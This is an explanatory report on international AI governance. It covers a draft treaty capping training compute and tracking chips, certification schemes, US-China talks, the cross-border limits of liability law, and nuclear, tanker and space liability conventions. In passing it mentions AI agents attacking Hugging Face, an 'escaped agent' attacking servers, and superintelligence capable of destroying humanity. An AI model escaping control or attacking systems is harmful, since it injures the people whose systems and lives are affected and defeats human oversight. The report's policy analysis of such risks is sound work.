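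The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is building superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove that a company was doing so. The limits depend on the number of operations used in training, which avoids the main difficulty with the definitions in the American bill to ban superintelligence.

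| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 operations | Prohibited, unless the coalition grants an exemption |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The ceiling of 10^24 training operations is a hundredth of the threshold at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about three times as many operations. The coalition could exempt safe specialised systems, such as those for medicine or self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

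A company planning a training run of 5 × 10^23 operations would have to show the coalition's technical staff its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so OpenAI would need a Chinese official's signature and DeepSeek an American's. The draft treaty forbids inspectors to take data away, but developers would still worry that inspectors would remember what they had seen.

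To enforce these limits, the coalition would track the chips used for training. Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find these groups and register every chip in them, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would need approval to move chips, and a broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Factories that the coalition could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

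Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to declared chips, because current hardware cannot reliably report how its owner is using it. Scher and colleagues think secure built-in monitoring would take another two to five years to develop. They also want "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites. But under the draft, an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, must approve these by consensus. Read literally, this would let either country block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule: a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its own executive council vote to stop it.

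The draft's most unusual provision is its limit on research. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the coalition would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about five after one year and two after two years to keep the same protection. After three years, a single chip would be too many. The draft therefore prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Medium-sized training runs could use only techniques on an approved list.

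Officials would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Monitoring research would be harder than counting chips, because ideas take up no physical space and use no power. In the United States, restrictions on publishing research would also face a First Amendment challenge.

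Countries that stayed outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one began to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take stronger measures to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against breaches of arms-control agreements. Such measures could extend to military strikes, like Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The threat of a strike might deter a small country, but carrying one out against a nuclear power could start a war.

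The draft treaty would do little to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face. It limits training, but the agents in that attack ran on a model that OpenAI had already trained. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty would need more intrusive controls on a model's use once the model can cause a catastrophe simply by running. Their design becomes less adequate the longer a treaty is delayed, because the models it would leave in use become more capable each year.

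### Certifying countries instead

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and certify countries that met them, but it would not license companies or judge individual models. Countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell AI chips to those countries.

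If a country stopped requiring safety tests and lost its certificate, all its AI exporters, including the careful ones, would lose foreign customers, giving them a reason to press their government to restore the tests. Aviation has a similar system. In January 2014 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that India's regulator did not meet international standards, and Indian airlines could not add flights to the United States until the FAA restored the country's rating in April 2015.

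The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, has also changed national laws by naming countries with weak controls. It put 23 countries and territories on a blacklist in 2000 and 2001 and had removed all of them by October 2006.

This method works best on countries that need access to foreign markets. It would be much harder to use against the United States or China, where most frontier developers are, because refusing their goods would also hurt the countries that imposed the ban. Customs officials would struggle to tell which goods AI had helped to make. Trade penalties also take months to work, and one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe in the meantime. Certification could therefore plausibly spread ordinary safety standards, which are easier to negotiate than a halt, but it would be a weak defence against extinction.

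### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI on 17 May 2024. The member states negotiated it with the European Union and 11 other countries, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* lists the EU, the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada among the signatories. Armenia signed in January 2026, according to Report's *Armenia signs CoE's AI convention* (2026).

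A country that has signed the convention is obliged to apply it only after ratifying it, and the convention needs five ratifications to take effect. The European Parliament has voted 455 to 101 for the EU to join, but the Council of the EU will make the final decision, according to sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*.

The convention is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, and lets each country decide how to address risks from other companies. It exempts national defence and most research on systems that are not yet in use. It provides for no inspections of data centres and sets no limit on computing power, so a frontier developer could comply fully and still train a model of any size.

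The United States and China have made much weaker legal commitments, but they matter more to frontier development. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, they announced further talks on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which agree on substance, although the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

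InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) says the announcement of a US-China channel for AI incidents did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents at home. Even this modest arrangement therefore depends on domestic law. If American law did not require OpenAI to report an attack like the one in July, the US government might have nothing to pass on to China.

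Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

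Bessent said after their meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. The understanding would not slow the training of commercial models either. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, and that Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Another summit was due in December.

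A broader agreement has some support, including inside the industry. ChinaTechNews.com reports that the September announcement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it.

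According to Scher and colleagues, developers whose leaders have warned about AI face a collective action problem. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has suggested that he joined the race because it would happen without him. A developer that slowed down alone would still face the danger from its rivals' models, so it has more reason to support limits that bind everyone. An agreement among American developers alone would not cover Chinese laboratories and could break antitrust law. Governments can solve both problems, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered to limit its own developers in return for limits on the other's.

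### Time to negotiate

AI could change a great deal while governments negotiated a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing START, their 1991 treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. Even a signed treaty may not take effect. The US president signed a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never taken effect.

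Governments have sometimes reached agreement faster by starting with a less ambitious treaty. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, took about nine months to negotiate in 1986 and 1987. Two dozen countries signed it at first, and they agreed only to freeze and then halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. They tightened the limits in 1990 and 1992, and the protocol now has 198 parties. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, much as Trager and colleagues propose for AI.

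Scher and colleagues likewise propose starting with transparency and measures to build trust. This makes an agreement more likely, but the early stages would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model, and they would give states more time to hide chips. The ozone negotiators also had an easier task because chemical companies could develop substitutes for the banned products, whereas a country that gives up more capable AI has nothing equivalent to replace it.

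### Hidden training

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. START, by contrast, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Verification can therefore make a large difference if there is something for inspectors to detect.

Scher and colleagues think the largest data centres are easy to locate from their buildings and power use, but expect small ones to be difficult to find. The table extends their figures on training speed to hidden groups of H100 chips.

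| Number of hidden chips | How hard to find | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Hard | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A hidden group of 1,000 chips could exceed the draft's ceiling in less than two weeks, so inspectors might well miss some violations. The same group would need about three years to reach the scale at which a company starts to count as a frontier developer under American statutes, though newer chips would shorten both times. For now, chip tracking is better at stopping the largest secret projects than at enforcing the exact ceiling.

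Scientists can detect violations of the ozone treaty by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018, they found that emissions of a banned chemical had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply. Secret AI training leaves no similar trace in the air, so inspectors would depend more on informants and intelligence agencies.

### Withdrawal

States can lawfully leave most arms-control treaties. In 2002 the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and in 2019 it left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

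The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept many countries from getting the bomb, so it is not a failure even though three or four nuclear-armed countries are outside it. An AI treaty might have less room for exceptions because, if the institute is right about the danger, a single superintelligence built by a country outside the agreement could kill everyone.

A country could also act much faster after leaving an AI treaty than North Korea did after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon more than three years after announcing its withdrawal. Under the institute's draft, a country that already had 100,000 H100s in a declared data centre could expel the inspectors and complete a run of 10^26 operations in 12 days. Declared sites are easier to watch and disable than hidden ones, but other governments would have little time to decide what to do.

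Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If members destroyed their chips and dismantled the factories, a country that withdrew might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues kept the chips in their design so that people could continue to use existing AI, and because they thought governments would accept this more readily.

### Outdated limits and concentrated power

If better algorithms made the draft's limits too loose, the head of the coalition's technical body could lower them at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States or China could therefore block an update that hurt its own developers. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries, and the result binds all parties.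 A similar rule would make an AI treaty more durable, though neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a rule that lets other countries outvote it.

The two countries' vetoes would also give them power over developers elsewhere. A French company would need both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a medium-sized training run, and they might refuse in order to protect their own countries' companies. Governments could misuse the powers to monitor chips and question researchers, particularly where courts cannot restrain them.

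Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative would concentrate power further. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest limiting officials to narrow powers, sharing control among several countries and making the system more transparent.

That reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. If it is decades away, the treaty would create intrusive powers long before the danger they are meant to prevent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that many countries will accept unequal rules, since it lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the others submit to inspections. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. Countries without frontier developers would probably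 want similar concessions in an AI treaty, such as guaranteed access to approved systems and a vote on when the restrictions end.

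## National law and treaties when developers are in different countries

Without a treaty, a government can still try to apply its own law to foreign developers. How well this works depends on whether the developer sells in the country, whether it keeps money there, and whether it belongs to another state.

### How far one country's law reaches

In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He never pursued the claim, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* cites it to show how complicated even one person's case becomes when the developer is abroad. Hood would have needed a court with jurisdiction over OpenAI, a rule for deciding which country's defamation law applied, and a way to collect any damages.

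An Australian court would probably have heard Hood's claim against OpenAI. In *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002), Australia's High Court let a Melbourne businessman sue an American publisher at home, under local law, because people there had downloaded its article. Collecting damages would have been harder, because a 2010 federal statute bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American protections for speech. Hood might have had to rely on whatever OpenAI owned in Australia.

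American courts also have limits on their jurisdiction, or power over a defendant. Courts in the state where a company is incorporated or has its headquarters can hear any claim against it. Courts in other states can hear only claims related to business that the company directed at their state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker lost four fingers in a British-made metal-cutting machine. The maker sold to Americans through a distributor in Ohio, and the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no jurisdiction because the company had not targeted the state.

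A foreign developer that sells subscriptions to New Jersey residents would find it hard to use that defence. In 2025 a federal appeals court let a Californian sue Shopify, a Canadian company, in California over tracking software it had placed on his phone. Congress might be able to widen the courts' jurisdiction further. The same year, in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization*, the Supreme Court upheld a statute that lets American victims of terrorism abroad sue Palestinian organisations in American courts. A federal AI law could include a similar clause for foreign developers whose systems harm Americans.

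The court must then choose which country's law to apply. EU courts usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. So if an American model failed and interrupted business in France and Germany, a French company could recover its purely economic losses, but a German one probably could not. Courts in many American states instead weigh how closely each place is connected to the dispute. American courts also assume that federal statutes apply only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise.

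A judgment against a developer is worth little if the developer keeps its money in a country whose courts will not enforce the judgment. The main treaty on enforcing foreign judgments, the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, applies in most of the EU and in the United Kingdom. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and China has not signed. Unless the developer is based in the country that gave the judgment, has a branch there or accepted its courts' jurisdiction, a tort judgment generally qualifies under the convention only if the harmful conduct took place in that country and the harm was death, physical injury or damage to tangible property. Stolen data and lost business do not count. Courts may also refuse to enforce punitive damages, which Weil's plan for uninsurable risks depends on.

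Courts sometimes enforce foreign judgments without a treaty. In 2009 a federal court in California ordered Robinson Helicopter to pay a Chinese judgment of about $6.5 million over a crash. In 2017 a court in Wuhan cited that case when it enforced a judgment from Los Angeles. But both cases involved ordinary commercial defendants and modest sums. A Chinese court might respond differently to a request to collect $10 billion from one of China's leading AI developers. Courts also generally refuse to collect another country's fines.

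If the developer's home country will not help collect damages, claimants can seize only what the developer has in their own country, such as bank accounts, servers and payments due from customers. A developer with $50 billion at home and $200 million in the United States is then judgment-proof there for any damages above $200 million. In the running example, the $20 million precaution would reduce its expected damages by only $1 million.

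Compulsory insurance can help when developers are abroad, because a government can require local cover before a foreign company enters its market. According to CSIS, control over insurance was effective against Iran in 2012. Nearly all the world's major oil terminals require tankers to have liability insurance, so when the United States and its European allies cut off cover for ships carrying Iranian crude, Iran's exports plummeted without any court having to find an Iranian company liable. But an AI service can reach users over the internet without passing through a port, so a government would have to rely on cloud providers, app stores and payment companies to turn uninsured developers away.

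Enforcing criminal law usually requires custody of the accused. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, and Chinese law forbids handing over Chinese citizens. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. Even between countries with a treaty, extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both. An executive charged under a new American offence of failing to prevent AI harm could therefore avoid extradition by staying in a country with no equivalent offence.

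Such an executive runs some risk of arrest when travelling abroad. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at Vancouver airport in 2018 at the request of the United States. Within days, China detained two Canadians. It released them almost three years later, when Meng went home after an agreement with American prosecutors. A government that arrests a foreign AI executive should expect similar retaliation.

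### Foreign sellers, open weights and government programmes

National law is easiest to enforce against a foreign company when it has local customers. Courts can seize what those customers owe it, and regulators can block its sales. The company may respond by leaving the market, which protects its money but doesn't fully protect the public, because an escaped agent can attack servers in a country where its developer sells nothing.

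A developer that publishes its model's weights may have no customers, staff or bank account in a country where the model is used. Companies there can run the model without paying the developer. A court there would have to decide whether making a file available worldwide counts as directing business at that country, and the developer could ignore the ruling. The government could order local websites to remove the weights, but copies would remain elsewhere.

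The companies that use an open model are easier to find than its developer. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on Meta's Llama and gives patients false information. The company's liability is fairly clear, but Meta's is unsettled. Holding local deployers liable, as the AI LEAD Act would when a court can't reach the developer, at least gives victims someone to sue. But it does nothing about a criminal who downloads the weights, or about a developer abroad that never has to pay damages.

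Another state's own AI programme is the hardest to restrain. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign states from lawsuits, with exceptions that include commercial activity and certain injuries inside the United States. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's lawsuit against Ethiopia for infecting his computer with spyware and recording his calls. The court held that the injury exception covers only wrongs that take place entirely in the United States, and Ethiopia had acted partly from abroad. A foreign army could make the same argument if its AI agents broke into American servers from abroad.

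Claimants who overcome sovereign immunity may still collect nothing. Missouri sued China over the coronavirus pandemic, and a federal appeals court allowed one claim, about hoarding protective equipment, because it concerned commercial activity. China did not appear in court, and in March 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion. Missouri then had to look for Chinese government property that it could lawfully seize.

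Private contractors may also try to claim a state's immunity. After the tanker *Prestige* broke up off Spain in 2002, France sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the ship. Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* reports that France's Court of Cassation rejected the bureau's claim of sovereign immunity. A laboratory that had built a model for its government might try the same defence, and other countries' courts might accept it.

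Weil accepts that liability starts to break down if governments nationalise AI, and adds that most regulation would have the same problem. In the United States, people harmed by federal employees' negligence can often sue the government, but they cannot rely on strict liability, recover punitive damages or claim for injuries that occur abroad. Most of his scheme would therefore not apply if a federal agency took over a laboratory. He also doubts that private laboratories can keep out hackers working for foreign states. If such a state stole a model and caused a disaster with it, victims might be able to sue only the company it was stolen from.

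### A race between two countries

The limited reach of national law matters more when developers compete. Suppose countries A and B each have one frontier developer. The payoffs in the table are made up for illustration. They measure how well each developer does after counting its sales and accidents, with the payoff for A's developer listed first.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
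| A is careful | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A is careless | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

Each developer gains by being careless, whatever its rival does. It gets 8 instead of 6 against a careful rival, and 3 instead of 2 against a careless one. Both are therefore careless and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both were careful.

Now suppose A passes a liability law that reduces a careless developer's payoff by 3, but the law reaches only A's developer. That developer would now get 5 from being careless if its rival is careful and 0 if its rival is careless, so it takes care. B's developer has no reason to change. A's developer ends up with 2 and B's with 8.

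The law raises the combined payoff from 6 to 10, but A's developer is worse off and its rival gains 5, so legislators in A who fear losing the race may refuse to pass it.

A's courts might also be able to collect part of the damages that B's developer could owe for carelessness. If they can collect a share s, carelessness costs the developer 3s. It then earns 6 if it is careful and 8 − 3s if it is careless, so it takes care once s is greater than two-thirds. If the share were only half, the developer would still prefer carelessness, which would earn it 6.5.

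A could compensate for its limited reach by charging more. With a charge of 5, it would need to reach only just over 40% of B's exposure, and its own developer would avoid the charge by being careful. But A cannot collect more than B's developer has within its reach, and that developer may leave A's market. If sales there are worth 1 to it, leaving and staying careless yields 7, which is still better than the 6 it would get by being careful. The charge makes it careful only if those sales are worth more than 2. Access to the American market might well be worth that much to a developer that depends on foreign customers, but not to one with a large domestic market or a government paying its costs.

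A treaty under which each country charged its own developer 3 for carelessness would make both careful, and each would get 6. This would work even if neither developer sold anything in the other's country. But each government would have to enforce the charge, and the other would have to be able to verify that it did. If B punished carelessness only half the time, its developer would again expect 6.5 from being careless, more than the 6 from being careful. Each government would have to punish carelessness more than two-thirds of the time, the same threshold as for market reach.

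Countries might get the same result without a formal treaty. Country A could pass a law that took effect only when country B had an equivalent one. B's developer would then get a payoff of 6 if B matched A's law and 3 if it didn't, so B should prefer to match it. But A would still need to know whether B was enforcing its own law.

The example depends on how much a careless developer gains. If a careless developer facing a careful rival expected only 5, because a disaster would hurt it as well, it would rather be careful too, and would choose carelessness only against a careless rival. Each developer would then mainly need evidence that the other was being careful, which a treaty can provide more easily than a penalty.

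### Treaties that harmonise liability

Some treaties on nuclear power, oil tankers and satellites leave these dangerous activities legal but make countries adopt common rules on who pays for accidents. Countries can use this kind of treaty to extend liability across borders without first agreeing to limit the activity.

| Treaties | Money available per accident | Members | United States and China | Use so far |
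|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris and Brussels conventions (nuclear) | €1.5 billion | 16 in Paris, 13 in Brussels | Neither | No payment from the joint fund |
| Convention on Supplementary Compensation (nuclear) | At least SDR 300 million nationally, plus SDR 117.9 million jointly | 12 | United States only | No payment from the joint fund |
| Tanker conventions | SDR 203 million, or SDR 750 million with the top layer | 123 in the main fund, 34 in the top layer | Hong Kong only, in the funds | More than 150 incidents |
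| Space Liability Convention | No limit | About 100 | Both | One formal claim, settled for C$3 million |

The SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, worth about $1.33 in March 2025.

Under the nuclear conventions, claims against a plant's operator normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. A Belgian farmer harmed by a French reactor can therefore claim under the same rules as a French farmer. But these rules apply only between member countries, according to WNTI's *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026). The Soviet Union belonged to none of the conventions when its Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. Soon afterwards, legal experts thought other countries had little chance of recovering their losses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*.

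Membership is still incomplete, and the required sums vary widely. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) lists a total of $15.35 billion for an American power reactor. Its entry for China, last updated in 2011, lists 300 million yuan (roughly $40 million) for a plant, plus 800 million yuan or more from the state. The joint fund would add only about 1% to the money available for an accident in the United States, but almost 40% in a country that provided the treaty's minimum of SDR 300 million.

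Even the amounts required in rich countries may be far too low. Japan requires 120 billion yen of financial security for a large nuclear reactor, but the owner of the Fukushima plant has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, with government support. The Paris Convention lets countries cap an operator's liability at €700 million, a small fraction of that compensation.

Tanker owners are also strictly liable up to a limit. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), an intergovernmental organisation, pay victims when compensation from the owner isn't enough. According to the IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025), the owner's limit for the largest ships is 89.77 million Special Drawing Rights, or about $119 million. The main fund raises the total available to about $270 million, and the Supplementary Fund raises it to almost $1 billion for countries that have joined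 it.

These conventions apply to foreign shipowners whom ordinary lawsuits often cannot reach. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of heavy oil needs proof of insurance to enter a member's port, even if it flies the flag of a country that has not joined. Victims can sue in the country where the damage occurred and claim directly from the insurer, so they can be compensated even if the owner's only asset was the ship that sank.

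Oil companies and other large importers finance the main fund in proportion to the tonnes of oil they receive by sea. For 2024, the levies for all purposes came to about four pence a tonne, or roughly £420,000 for a company that received 10 million tonnes. The levy does not depend on how safe the ships are, so it gives importers little reason to choose careful shipowners. A voluntary agreement under which shipowners refund half of what the Supplementary Fund pays restores some incentive, though that fund has never paid compensation.

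Such a fund can pay claims even when there is nobody to sue, as happened after the barge *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago in February 2024 and polluted the coasts of Tobago and Bonaire. Nobody has established who owned the barge, it had no insurer, and the tug linked to it escaped from arrest in Angola. By the end of 2025, the main fund had paid the equivalent of about $6.5 million towards claims of $48.5 million, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). It had also paid about $41 million over the *Princess Empress* spill in the Philippines, where most claimants were in the fishing industry.

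The main fund works less well for large disasters. After the *Prestige* spill, its limit covered only about 15% of what a Spanish court had awarded the country's claimants. The system also depends on shipowners buying real insurance, but Western sanctions on Russian oil have encouraged a growing fleet of old tankers with doubtful cover. According to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*, member countries at a November 2025 meeting worried that the fund would have to pay for those ships' spills.

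Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a country that launches an object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, without proof of fault and without a limit. This applies even if a private company owns the object. Governments therefore have a reason to supervise their space companies, and many pass on the cost to them. The United States, for instance, can require a licensed launch company to carry up to $500 million of insurance against claims by third parties.

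The convention has had one real test. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, fell on northern Canada and scattered debris from its nuclear reactor over a vast area. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed C$6 million from the Soviet Union, which agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Without a settlement, either government could have asked for a claims commission, but its award would have been binding only if both had agreed to that beforehand. Because the sum was small, the settlement is weak evidence that a rival superpower would pay a very large claim.

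### What the conventions offer for AI

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* considers applying four features of such schemes to AI: strict liability, payment by a designated company, a collective compensation fund and sharing of losses between countries. It does not propose a particular treaty. Its examples come mainly from nuclear power, vaccines and financial crises, but the tanker and space conventions suit some AI harms better.

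Strict liability would be the easiest feature to adopt, since each country could put it in a statute. Countries would still have to agree on what counts as an AI accident, which can be harder to recognise than a spill of heavy oil. For example, an AI agent might be one of several causes of a bank failure.

Designating who pays is harder. A reactor has one operator, but several companies in different countries may have trained, modified and deployed an AI system. The paper calls finding the right one "arguably bordering on the practically infeasible". That is too pessimistic for catastrophes caused by frontier models. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so a treaty could direct those claims to the company that did the original run. This would be unfair to a developer whose model somebody else had made dangerous, but the developer could seek repayment from them. The paper's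 objection is stronger for everyday harm from small models, where the company at the end of the chain may be a start-up with no money.

For AI, the tanker rule, which lets victims sue where the damage occurred, is better than the nuclear rule, which sends them all to the courts of the country where the accident happened. An agent running in a Virginia data centre could harm companies in 40 countries, and having to sue in Virginia would discourage many from claiming. But the tanker rule would require a way to divide limited funds among claims in 40 countries' courts. The tanker fund had to divide limited money among claimants when the *Prestige* claims exceeded its limit.

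A compensation fund would be most useful when nobody can identify the responsible developer, or when the harm comes from open weights published by a company that no longer exists. A levy on developers, like the one on oil importers, would pay for the fund without taxpayers' money, though the amount would need to depend on each developer's safeguards as well as its computing power.

Poorer countries may be unable to afford high minimum amounts of insurance. The paper cites the COVID-19 vaccine schemes, which compensated people for injuries without requiring proof of fault, including in countries with weak courts. In January 2026, members of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation agreed to stop charging countries without reactors for its nuclear fund. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation*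 (2026) estimates that this will shrink the fund by about £4,000. This suggests that an AI fund could admit countries without frontier developers free of charge, at almost no cost to the other members.

The paper predicts that competition between the United States and China will be the main obstacle, and their record in other industries supports that. The United States stayed out of the tanker funds and wrote its own oil spill law. China has joined none of the nuclear liability conventions. The two countries also want AI insurance for different reasons. CSIS reports that China is making it more available so that companies will adopt AI faster. A treaty that only required insurance could therefore result in Chinese insurers supporting rapid deployment while American insurers demanded precautions.

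Both countries do belong to the Space Liability Convention, and its approach would cover government programmes, which the other schemes largely leave out. If each state were liable for harm caused by any large model trained on its territory, it could not avoid liability by nationalising a laboratory. But one government would have to claim compensation from the other, and a powerful state could refuse to pay.

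### Whether liability can replace a treaty

No leading advocate of liability claims that one country's courts can deal with developers everywhere. Hanson comes closest, but even the early readers who saw merit in his scheme, such as Yudkowsky, had worldwide enforcement in mind.

Weil wants liability at the centre of AI policy but acknowledges that liability alone does not solve international coordination or stop developers from moving to countries with weaker rules. He suggests a treaty under which countries, above all the United States and China, would enforce one another's tort judgments. In the race example, B's courts would enforce A's judgments against B's developer, so leaving A's market would no longer protect it. Weil thinks such a treaty would solve much of the problem but may not be feasible. It would require Chinese courts to take money from Chinese developers and give it to Americans,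 and American courts to do the reverse.

Others give liability a smaller role. Van der Merwe and his co-authors think it should fill gaps in regulation. They are writing about domestic law, but their view applies more strongly abroad, where a court has even less power to fill those gaps. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* treats liability as a complement to prevention, covering the harms that prevention misses, and predicts that countries will need several layers of compensation and shared risk. The British government takes a comparable view of nuclear accidents. It regards membership of liability treaties as the best way to manage the risk of cross-border damage, and leaves safety to separate rules.

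Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute come closest to saying that only a treaty would be enough. If they are right that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, a treaty on damages would not help, and a country could make its own developers perfectly careful and its people could still die because of a mistake made in another country.

Weil's own argument against using the American nuclear scheme as a model gives some support to this view. He writes that regulators cannot write rules that would make arbitrarily capable AI safe, "short of enforcing a global ban" on models above some level of capability. He would instead make developers bear the whole risk so that they look for safer methods, but this works only if they find those methods before building something catastrophic. Scher and colleagues doubt that there would be enough time, so they want states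 to stop the largest training runs first.
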